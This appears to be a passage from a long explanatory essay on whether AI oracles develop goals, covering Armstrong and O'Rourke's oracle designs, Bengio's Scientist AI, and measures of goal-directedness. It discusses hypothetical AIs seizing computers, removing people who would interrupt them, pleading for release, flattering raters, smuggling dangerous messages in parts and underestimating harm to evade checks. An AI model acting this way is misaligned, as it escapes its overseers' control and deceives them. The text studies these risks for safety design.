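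In the 2023 discussion under Soares's post, Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, said that people can plan the world's destruction without wanting it. He granted that he would need a goal-directed search to find such a plan, but said the goal would be to answer a question from Paul Christiano. Bensinger thought that Herd would have further reasons for answering. In his view, an AI good enough at answering sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, and "answer questions" probably wouldn't be the main one.

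Herd maintained that he does make answering questions a goal. He argued that people can't trace how each action will eventually bring them food or status, so they rely on a rough estimate of its value in the situation. If he is right, a goal can guide someone's work without being a calculated step towards a deeper goal. But the estimate still reflects what that person has found rewarding, so Herd's example doesn't show that anyone can answer hard questions without wanting anything.

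David Johnston, another participant, distinguished explaining a solution from pursuing it. Suppose an engineer asks an oracle how to protect a power line from a storm, and it gives excellent instructions. If a storm then threatens the oracle's own power supply, its ability to give those instructions doesn't mean it will protect the supply so that it can finish its next answer.

Johnston's distinction shows that skill at answering questions is different from having a goal. Whatever gives a system that skill might also give it a goal, but Bensinger's inference needs an account of how. The search for an answer might require a goal, or training might create one by accident. Answers might also steer the events they describe, and people might add a goal on purpose.

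### The search for an answer

Years before this exchange, Yudkowsky had argued that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think. He said it has to plan what knowledge to acquire, work out what matters in its data, and find a good answer among a vast number of possible responses. One reader asked why this should be a problem if the oracle's only goal is to answer questions correctly.

Steven Byrnes considers an AI that people ask for a plan to build tiny machines. He argues that if the plan requires new insights, the only way to get it is to construct an agent-like process that is trying to create it. The process would choose among actions such as rereading a journal article or thinking through a possibility. It would set itself subgoals, such as learning more about boron chemistry, and it would plausibly need to monitor its own thinking to choose them well.

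Byrnes calls these actions internal because none of them affects the outside world. Seizing more computers to understand boron chemistry better would be an external action, even though it would serve the same subgoal. If the process took only internal actions, he wouldn't worry about what it did while it was running. But as far as he knows, nobody can build a powerful AI agent that would definitely keep to them.

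The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Software that searches for solutions in a sophisticated way may also plan the search itself, including which areas to explore, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It may then find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt it. Like the route that avoided the robot's switch, such a plan could score highest even if the software had no desire for power.

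Suppose each hour of computing gives a system a 5% chance of finding the answer, independently of the other hours. With the 20 hours its operators allow, its chance of success is 64%. If it took over two more machines and got 60 hours, its chance would be 95%. A process that scores its plans only by the chance of finding the answer will therefore take over the machines if that is one of the plans it considers, but not if it can only choose how to divide the 20 hours among different lines of thought.

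A question-answering system with internet access is harder to confine than a chess engine, because it can use the same connection to request a journal article or rent a server. Byrnes is probably right that answering very hard questions requires a process with goals about its own thinking. Whether that process would use means outside the system to achieve those goals depends on what it knows, what it can do and how it scores its plans. His argument also leaves open whether any of these goals would persist after the question is answered.

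Byrnes would not be reassured to learn that an oracle had no goal of answering, because he also worries that the AI might hand over a booby trap that looks like a plan for tiny machines. He says that to rule this out, people need to be confident that the AI really is trying to make the plan they asked for. Someone who can check the whole answer needs less of this confidence, but Byrnes doubts that people could reliably tell good plans from traps in such a difficult field.

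### What training on answers rewards

Bensinger doubts that "answer questions" would be an oracle's main goal because of Soares's claim that a system may come to want something that merely correlated with its training target. For example, an oracle might come to want its readers' approval or a world that is easy to predict. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an oracle trying to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do so by making the world more predictable.

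Linch Zhang has argued that ordinary predictive training doesn't lead a system to develop goals of its own. A predictor can't alter its training data, so training doesn't select for systems that steer the world. A weather model trained on records from 1987, for instance, can't improve its score by changing whether it rained that year. Natural selection is different, because animals that changed their surroundings could leave more descendants as a result.

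The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa replied that a question-answering system may do the same kind of thinking as an agent. To predict a general's next order, for example, a system may have to work out which order would best help the general win. The general has to do the same work, and a system that can do it has most of what it needs to plan for itself.

Zhang's argument shows that training doesn't reward steering, but not that it removes a tendency to steer. Two predictors could be equally accurate on the 1987 records even if one of them would make the weather more predictable given the chance. Training would favor neither unless the extra goal made that predictor less accurate. Kwa's point gives some reason to think that such a goal might require little extra, since the system would already have the planning skill. But it doesn't explain why the system would use that skill for a goal of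 its own, and porby's argument that broad predictive training keeps a model neutral is a reason to doubt that it would.

Zhang's argument also fails when answers can affect later training data. Suppose a company tests two versions of a traffic forecaster for a month each. The first version's forecasts spread drivers over many roads, where small accidents cause delays that are hard to predict. The second version's forecasts send almost everyone onto the motorway, which jams at eight every morning. If the company keeps the more accurate version, it will keep the one that causes the jam. Neither version has to want anything for this to happen, but after many rounds the company will have selected for forecasts that make traffic predictable.

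Training on people's reactions creates a similar problem. When human raters score an oracle's answers, flattery or false confidence may earn a higher score than an honest "I don't know". The rater's opinion is a small part of the world, and this training rewards the oracle for changing it. Zhang's argument is therefore strong for a predictor that has only learned from fixed records, but much weaker for a commercial assistant trained on such ratings.

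### Answers that change what they describe

Even an oracle that has no goal beyond accuracy can influence events, because people act on its answers. Suppose a bank will survive as long as its customers stay calm. If the oracle predicts failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it predicts survival, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either prediction would come true, so accuracy can't determine which one the oracle gives. Bengio and colleagues point out that a purely predictive AI would in effect be free to choose between such self-fulfilling predictions.

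Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built a small simulation of this effect. Their oracle forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose investors and customers react to what it predicts. If a company would have made a profit of *b* without a forecast, and the public sees a forecast of *f*, it makes

profit = 0.7*b* + 0.6*f*.

A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. The forecast would have been correct if it had stayed unpublished.

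If developers scored this oracle on actual profits, it would score best by making a self-fulfilling forecast. Setting the profit equal to *f* gives *f* = 1.75*b*, which is 10.5 for this company. Predicting 10.5 would get a perfect score and raise the company's profit by 75%. Such training could teach a system to exploit its influence on readers even if its developers only wanted accurate forecasts.

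#### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs to deal with this problem. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants as much reward as possible, and could give at least one answer that would persuade people to release it, after which it could get the maximum reward.

In their *counterfactual oracle*, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The rule is

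R = *I* × S(F, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, F is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when *o* is the expected value of F. Squared error with a minus sign is a score of this kind. If a profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, the average squared error is (*o* − 6)² + 4, so the best answer is 6.

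Suppose the system hides 1% of answers and S is 100 minus the squared error. The table shows the oracle's reward for three possible answers about the company that would make 6 without a forecast.

| Answer | Reward if people read it | Reward if it stays hidden | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast of 6 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| A forecast of 10.5 | 0 | 79.75 | 0.80 |
| A plea for release, with no forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 |

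The forecast of 10.5 loses because it comes true only when people read it, and the oracle gets no reward in that case. The plea could persuade a reader, but the oracle gets no reward for that either. Changing the 1% would raise or lower all the expected rewards together, so the forecast of 6 would still be best.

The simulation's oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. As it trained, its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict profits in a world where nobody saw its predictions. By the formula above, a company's profit would end up 30% higher than a perfect forecast of this kind.

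The design has other limits:

- The automatic system must be able to check the answer later. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people have to test the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden.
- The oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the system hides 1% of them, 1,000 training examples require about 100,000 questions.
- People mustn't put the same question to a second oracle when the first answer stays hidden. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict what would happen once people had read the second one's answer.
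- The oracle must have no way of manipulating the automatic system that scores it.

A deeper limitation is that the design controls the oracle through reward, so it works only if the oracle cares about nothing but its reward for the current question, as Armstrong and O'Rourke assume. If training had accidentally given the oracle a desire for something else, such as a more predictable world, it might still use the answers that people read to pursue that desire. The design removes one incentive to manipulate readers, but it can't guarantee that a trained system has no others.

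#### Limiting the list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can give only answers that its operators have listed as safe. In the extreme case it can answer only "yes" or "no", so it is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. For more general questions, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers. This protection doesn't depend on what the oracle wants, as long as the permitted answers really are safe and the oracle has no other way to escape.

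A safe list can become unsafe if operators use it repeatedly. Suppose they trust any message of up to 5 bits, enough for 32 possible answers, but have a question with 1,024. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check the first half before asking for the second, but if they can only check both halves together, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message. A single oracle could also supply such a message in parts over several questions, so it must be designed to maximize only the reward for its next answer.

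The list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. If an oracle names the company whose shares will rise most next week, investors may buy those shares and make the answer true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. For asking which research project is most promising, they also suggest funding both the project the oracle names and another chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its project does than the random one.

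An oracle limited to a short list of safe answers can help people choose among options they already have. It can't give a detailed plan for inventing something new, because such a plan wouldn't fit on the list. But Soares and Byrnes think an oracle would most need goals when asked for that kind of plan.

### People who would rather have an agent

An oracle that forms no goals of its own might still become part of an agent. Herd thought this mattered more than whether an oracle would develop goals by itself. He expected people to turn any oracle into an agent quickly, because a system that does things is more useful than one that explains how to do them. He said that for any task more complicated than answering a single email, the user will give the system a goal that may involve subgoals.

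The pseudonymous writer Gwern set out the economic case for agents in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An agent can act without waiting for a person to approve each step. If a task has 200 steps and a person takes five minutes to approve each one, the approvals alone take nearly 17 hours. An agent that takes ten seconds per step finishes the whole task in about 33 minutes.

Gwern also argued that agents would be better at finding answers. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem. If Gwern is right, a company that wanted only answers might still prefer an agent. The advantage is smaller when people can make those choices well themselves, or when a mistake would be so serious that someone would have to check each step anyway.

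Turning an oracle into an agent is easy, since it takes only a scaffold like the ones Greenblatt described. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could do this by accident as well as on purpose.

The least speculative way a question-answering system might get a goal is for developers to turn it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading AI companies are already trying to build general-purpose agents.

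### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, leads one of the most detailed attempts to design an oracle without goals. He and his colleagues call it Scientist AI, because its purpose is to explain the world without trying to change it. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe agency as resting on three pillars, each of which comes in degrees:

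- *Affordances* are the actions available to a system, which determine how much it can affect the world.
- *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome to another when everything else is equal.
- *Intelligence* means acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it.

Scientist AI's designers argue that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to it) to pose the risk of escaping human control. They keep the intelligence but aim to eliminate goal-directedness and limit affordances to calculating probabilities. Removing any one of the three would be enough in principle, but they restrict two in case one restriction fails.

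By their definition, a classifier that learns to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but one that artificially gives one category twice the weight of another has a preference. They also don't consider a language model goal-directed if it has only learned to model human text. They think developers typically make it goal-directed by training it further on instructions and human ratings.

#### How the design works

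Scientist AI has two main parts. A *world model* generates causal theories that would explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Theories get more weight if they are shorter and predict the data better. If two theories of a new drug have equal weight, and one implies a 40% chance of liver damage while the other implies none, the machine would report a 20% chance. A system that used only the second theory would report no risk.

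The design also separates what people write from what is true. If the data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system treats it as evidence that someone wrote those words, and assigns a separate probability to the claim being true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will let the system learn from human writing without imitating the writers' motives.

They acknowledge that agency could return in several ways, and they propose a safeguard for each.

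| How agency could return | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Training rewards effects on the world | Train on a fixed set of data, with no feedback from real events |
| A prediction influences the event it describes | Ask what would happen if the answer had no influence, and have a second copy assess the harm of releasing it |
| A contradictory question allows any answer | Reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely unlikely |
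| The system carries a goal from one question to the next | Start afresh with every question |
| A theory of the data contains a hidden goal | Favour short theories that predict the data well |
| A user turns the system into an agent | Use another copy to block harmful answers, and support this with security measures and law |

Contradictory questions could let a system with a hidden aim choose whichever answer served that aim without losing accuracy. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so no answer is more correct than any other.

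Bengio and colleagues argue that hidden goals are unlikely because each extra bit in a theory halves its prior probability. Ten bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would make the theory 1,024 times less likely. They add that a system with limited computing power would predict less accurately if it spent some of that power on plotting. But the penalty for length is small compared with the effect of a large body of data. A theory makes up for ten extra bits if it assigns each of just ten independent observations twice the probability that its rival does. The argument therefore works only against goals that don't come with better predictions, and Kwa raised the possibility of one that does. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

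They also concede that asking the system for action plans could bring back the risk of instrumental goals, even though it has no reward function. Searching for plans that are likely to succeed may resemble maximising a reward, and the search may find loopholes in the safety rules.

#### The safety argument of 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for part of this case. Its central requirement is that training be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers never select or adjust the predictor based on what happens after people use its answers. This would rule out both the traffic company's method of choosing a forecaster and reinforcement learning that rewards effects on the world.

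Ordinary software would use the predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the log-odds of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and would withhold the answer if the increase exceeded a threshold. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 5% with it. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 1 to 19, which is a factor of about 5.2, and the log-odds rise by the natural logarithm of that factor, about 1.65. With a threshold of 1, the software would withhold the answer.

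A predictor with a hidden aim could defeat this check by underestimating the harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to cause a disaster. They prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor under certain assumptions, including that dangerous predictors are very rare among the possible starting points and that training doesn't push towards them.

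Random errors would almost never line up this way. If a disaster required 30 particular underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 30 would be 1 in 10³⁰. But a single hidden goal could produce all 30, so the errors wouldn't be independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariant training doesn't directly reward such a goal, so it could only arise by accident. Much then depends on how rare these accidents are, which Zhang also left open.

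The result doesn't prove that Scientist AI would be safe. It doesn't cover misuse, or harm from honest mistakes that aren't coordinated. It measures safety by what the predictor could reasonably infer from its data, so the check could miss a danger that the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio leads this work, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and offers no absolute guarantee.

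The design is partly consistent with Byrnes's view that hard problems require search. LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. In the 2026 design, any agency needed for creative thought goes into separate code that people can inspect and the predictor can restrain. This makes the search easier to monitor, but the estimator still has to recognise any dangerous ideas the generator proposes.

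#### Criticism and results so far

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques, including Scientist AI, against seven general ways such techniques could fail. They criticize Scientist AI mainly because they expect that for the foreseeable future it would be substantially less capable than models trained in the usual way, which would give companies a strong incentive to use something else.

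Dung and Mai question whether removing agency from an AI system is possible, and whether it would be enough to make the system safe. Agency might emerge "naturally, perhaps even almost inevitably" in capable systems. A superintelligent chatbot that initially lacked agency might still manipulate people into giving it more tools, or someone might misuse it. Even so, of the seven techniques they analyzed, Scientist AI was one of the two with the fewest failure modes. It was also the only one they judged safe from the danger that a system behaves well in training but badly elsewhere, because it doesn't rely on training a system to have good goals. They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on theoretical reasoning instead of tests.

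Dung and Mai suggested that publicly funded projects might pay for this kind of safety when private companies wouldn't. Bengio had launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, Canada committed C$150 million to the Scientist AI project and Germany promised €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

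In November 2026, Be Giant still described Scientist AI as something that researchers were building. The two papers on Scientist AI that LawZero featured on its research page that month report no results from a trained system. The experimental paper featured beside them tested existing language models. Researchers interfered with the models' internal activity during one sentence and asked them which sentence it was, and the models often answered with perfect accuracy. Until someone trains a Scientist AI, the size of the loss in capability and the claim that goals wouldn't emerge will both remain guesses.

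## How wanting could be told apart from planning

If someone trains a Scientist AI, its designers will need a way to check that it has no goals of its own. Checking whether it acts as though it were maximising something would not work, because any sequence of behaviour maximises some *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. Every system would therefore count as having a goal.

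### Why everything maximises something

A machine can press a left button or a right button, and it makes three presses: left, right, right. We can write a utility function that gives 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven possible sequences. The machine did exactly what a perfect maximiser of this function would have done. If it had pressed right three times, another function would have fitted equally well. By the same reasoning, we could say that a coin that landed tails, heads, heads wanted to land that way.

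We can always write such a function after seeing the behaviour, because it contains only a copy of that behaviour. It doesn't help us predict the fourth press, just as attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern didn't help Dennett predict what it would do.

Suppose the two buttons steer a toy train, and over 20 presses the train heads for a lamp. There are about a million possible sequences of 20 presses, so a function that singles out one of them needs 20 bits, the same number as a list of the presses. "It goes to the lamp" is a shorter description of a long run, and it also predicts what the train will do if someone moves the lamp. A useful definition of wanting therefore depends on whether a goal predicts behaviour better, or more briefly, than a rival description.

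MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, mention that researchers can rule out the trivial goals by penalising complicated utility functions, or by considering only goals about something other than the system's own actions, such as where the train ends up. The second method matters for language models, whose actions are words. A model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt would get a perfect score for wanting to write exactly that reply, but the score would not show whether the model wanted the reply to have any particular effect.

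### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation that compares two explanations of how something moves. On the "device" explanation, it follows a table of reactions, such as turning right at a wall. On the "agent" explanation, it has a goal and mostly chooses good moves for reaching it. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out how probable the observed moves would be if the system were a device, averaging over many possible tables of reactions.
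2. Work out how probable they would be if it were an agent, averaging over possible goals and rates of error.
3. Starting from even odds, divide the agent figure by the sum of the two figures. The result is the probability that the system is an agent.

A simplified version of the calculation compares one agent with one device. A robot in a corridor chooses between left and right ten times, and each time it goes towards its charger. An agent that heads for the charger but makes a mistake 10% of the time would do this with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the charger is always on the left, a device that goes left 90% of the time would do this with the same probability, so the odds stay even. If the charger is on the right in five of the ten trials, the probability for the device falls to 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 0.000006, and the odds in favour of the agent become 59,049 to 1. The robot goes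 to the charger every time in both cases, so the difference in odds comes entirely from moving the charger.

Orseau and colleagues tested the full method in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices reacted to what was directly ahead and to their last move, which allows more than 200 trillion tables of reactions. Their agents wanted to reach one of the balloons. The odds in this table follow from the probabilities the researchers report.

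| What the system did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because the balloon was much harder to reach, so a system without a goal would have been unlikely to get there.

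In another trial, the system set off towards one balloon and then turned to a different one. The device explanation did better than the explanation that the system was an agent with a single fixed goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent explanation was favoured by about 700 trillion to 1. Allowing such changes makes sense for people, who often change their minds, but a route finder would make the same moves if its user typed in a new destination halfway through a journey. So the method can detect that a system is pursuing goals, but not who supplied them.

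It doesn't show whether the system searches for plans either. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that can choose strong moves without looking ahead. Describing that network as wanting to win at Go is still far simpler than listing its weights, the numbers set during training.

### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random. They call this *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, where entropy is a measure of randomness. Their example is a mouse choosing between left and right, with cheese on one side.

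They start by choosing a utility function, such as 1 point if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The mouse might be good or bad at finding cheese, so for each rate of success they construct the most random behaviour that achieves it. This keeps them from assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its skill. They then pick whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the mouse actually does, and compare its predictions with random guesses. In symbols,

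MEG = max over *q* of the average of Σ [ln *q*(*d*) − ln(1/*n*)],

where *q* is one of the constructed behaviours, *q*(*d*) is the probability it gives to the decision the mouse made, *n* is the number of options, and the sum runs over all the mouse's decisions.

Suppose a system has two options and picks the one that serves the goal 90% of the time. The best prediction also gives that option a 90% chance, so the score for one decision is

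0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.37.

The score is in *nats*, units of information based on natural logarithms. A system that always picks the goal option scores 0.69, one that picks it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The score measures evidence. For example, if a system picks the goal option in nine out of ten decisions, that record is about 40 times as probable under a prediction based on the goal as under a coin flip.

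A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because that is equally unlikely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such scores a minus sign if researchers want to tell the two mice apart.

In a test of the measure, a simulated agent crossed a grid of 4 by 10 squares beside a cliff. Its score fell towards zero as more of its moves became random. The score for reaching the goal area also fell when that area was made bigger, even though the agent still moved perfectly, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that something was trying to succeed. A low score can therefore mean that the task was too easy to show whether the agent had a goal.

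MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must score at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. In their words, an agent directed at next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow". People looking for long-term goals therefore don't have to wait months for evidence. But the result also means that behaviour alone may not show whether the system wants the nearer outcome for its own sake or only as an instrumental goal.

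### The same score until the request changes

To see what such a score can't show, imagine two planners that each choose whether to fill or empty a reservoir. One does what the engineers ask 90% of the time. The other wants the reservoir full and fills it 90% of the time, whatever they ask. During a dry month, every request is to fill it, so the planners behave identically. The next month, half the requests are to fill it and half to empty it.

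| Requests | Goal used to predict the planner | Score of the planner that follows requests | Score of the attached planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to fill | A full reservoir | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All to fill | Whatever the engineers ask for | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Half to fill, half to empty | A full reservoir | 0 | 0.37 |
| Half to fill, half to empty | Whatever the engineers ask for | 0.37 | 0 |

No amount of data from the dry month could separate the planners, so the goal-swap test changes the request. MacDermott and colleagues say that the goals we consider for a system that takes instructions should be allowed to depend on the instruction. If we allow this and pick whichever goal fits best, both planners score 0.37 in the second month too. The score shows only that some goal predicts each planner well. To find out whether a planner is attached to a full reservoir, we have to look at which goal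 fits it best.

Who makes the new request also matters. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates a system's sense of purpose partly by how well it resists adversarial redirection. A system that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect scores 1 on their scale, just above a system with no goal. The reservoir planner is safer if its engineers can redirect it at will, but it has a security flaw if a stranger can. A good goal-swap test should therefore include requests from people the system ought to obey and from people it ought to ignore.

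### Lowering the value of the food

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever triggers a habit. While the food keeps coming, nobody can tell which by watching. In *outcome devaluation*, a test associated with Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, researchers lower the food's value to the rat and see whether it still presses.

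*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a typical experiment. Rats learn to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar water. The experimenters then give them one of the two rewards until they no longer want it. Finally, the rats get both levers together, but neither delivers a reward. They typically press more on the lever for the reward they still want. Withholding the rewards is essential, because a rat that received one could learn during the test that pressing now brings something it doesn't want.

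*Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* gives a formula for expressing the result as an index: presses for the valued reward minus presses for the devalued one, divided by all presses. A rat that presses 60 times for sugar water and 20 times for devalued pellets scores 0.5. A rat that presses each lever 40 times scores 0, which suggests habit.

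A rat that has just eaten might also press less because it is full, whatever food the lever brings. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* controls for this by testing mice twice, once after they spend an hour eating the pellets they had been earning and once after they eat ordinary grain. The grain also fills them up but leaves the pellets as attractive as before.

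According to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), experimenters have also devalued food by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes animals ill. Heavily trained animals often kept performing the action that used to bring the food, out of habit.

#### What devaluation separates

Devaluation tests distinguish acting for an outcome's current value from acting out of habit, but they don't distinguish planning from wanting. A route finder would easily pass one, because it stops giving directions when the user no longer wants to go to the airport and clears the destination.

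An animal or program can also pass the test without planning step by step. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that the results of the early experiments could be explained by a *successor representation*, a stored record of which situations tend to follow from each action. If the record links the left lever to pellets, the system only has to multiply the strength of that link by the pellets' current value, and it will stop pressing when that value drops to zero. To detect such a system, experimenters would have to change what the lever leads to, which would make the stored record wrong.

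Psychologists also run a test that changes the link between action and reward. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes this test, *contingency degradation*, in which the animal starts to receive the food whether or not it presses the lever, and then presses less. The reservoir planner could be tested the same way. If rain is about to fill the reservoir anyway, a planner that wants a full reservoir can stop pumping to save electricity, while one with a habit of pumping will keep going.

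#### A counterpart for AI

A devaluation test for an AI system would need four things:

- two actions that the system has learned to take for two different outcomes
- a way to make one outcome less valuable without rewarding or punishing the action that leads to it
- a test period with no feedback
- a copy of the system for which nobody has changed the value of either outcome

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that researchers can copy a trained machine exactly, which nobody can do with a person. They recommend comparing repeated runs of each copy, since identical copies don't always act alike.

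Changing the value of an outcome is harder. A rat's food loses value when the rat is full, but an AI system has no obvious equivalent of hunger. Its outcomes might get their value from the user's request, or from something the network learned from its training score. Suppose developers train a game-playing network to collect apples and pears, and afterwards set the score for apples to zero. If the network no longer receives a score, it can't react to the change. Rats have a similar limitation. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment by Balleine (1992) in which rats that weren't hungry learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. When they later became hungry, they pressed no more than rats that weren't hungry, unless they had already tried the food while hungry. A system that fails to adjust may have received no information that the value has changed.

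If developers told a language model that apples are now worthless, it might stop collecting them because a sensible character in a text would. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation. They re-examined an experiment in which GPT-4 scored as more anxious on a questionnaire after reading about a trauma and less anxious after reading a relaxation exercise. They asked three models from other companies to predict how a person would score, and all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxious state or was continuing the text in a likely way. None of the 43 studies they audited had ruled out the extrapolation explanation.

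For changes that come from training, they propose a *told copy*, which is the model from before the training, given only a description of it. If developers train a model to collect apples and it keeps collecting them after the developers announce that apples are worthless, they can give the told copy a description of the training and the same announcement. If the told copy also keeps collecting apples, reading about the training might be enough to produce the behavior. If it doesn't, the training probably did something that the description couldn't, provided that the copy can use such descriptions in other tasks.

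Even then, persistence could be a habit or an attachment to apples. An obstacle can help tell these apart. If someone locks the orchard gate, a system with a habit will probably keep trying the gate, while one attached to apples may look for a gap in the fence. A rat that stops pressing shows that it was pressing for the food, whereas an AI that stops because its user has withdrawn a request shows that its goal depended on the user, at least for that task.

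### How hard language models try

MEG gives a low score both to a system that doesn't care about a goal and to one that is bad at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

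(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.4 cm if it makes full use of that skill, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain its skill allows, which is 1.2 ÷ 2.4, or 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

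Everitt and colleagues estimated ability by giving each model parts of the task separately. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a good estimate required averaging several. Besides building the tall tower, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, they also had to build the towers while 20% of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. A final task combined all of these.

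The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs for each setting. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

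The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable trait. The ranking also roughly matched their persistence in a separate test. In that test, a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

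These scores depend on an accurate estimate of ability. If a model can't work out how the parts fit together, its poor planning will look like lack of effort, although the models' written reasoning suggested that such failures were rare. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because those often invented the results of their own actions. Companies have since released much more capable systems, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

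More importantly for the question of wanting, the study measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt. A low score might mean that a model has no strong goals, or that it has a different goal, such as finishing quickly, which Everitt and colleagues suggest training might encourage. A high score doesn't show attachment to the goal either, because the model might work just as hard on the opposite task if someone asked.

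### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that better experiments can solve these problems. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result always depends on how the observer describes the system, its surroundings and its possible goals.

Their main example is again a mouse heading for cheese. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want the cheese now, or to claim it for later. Adding another condition can make each goal more specific, and they see no general way to decide where to stop. They raise the same difficulty for a language model that seems to be trying to block administrators from its server.

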